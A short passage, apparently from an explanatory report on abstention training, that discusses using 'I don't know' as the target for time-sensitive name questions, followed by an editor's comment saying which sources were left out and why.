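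The K2-Horizon reviewers use "I don't know" as the target for questions whose answer is a name that may go out of date. This avoids teaching the model to commit to the name, but it also discards the name, which could be kept by giving it along with the date when it was correct.

<!-- Note to the editor: this section does not use the Nature article or its supplement (S3, S6). The researcher's note says that the tool marked the article "not to be used" and asks you to confirm the copy, and no confirmation is on file. The SimpleQA results with stated penalties are therefore missing; if you confirm the copy, they belong after the paragraph on "Reproducing the experiments". The pages also held no detailed account of a 2025-2026 reinforcement learning study, so that part gives only the reward arithmetic. -->
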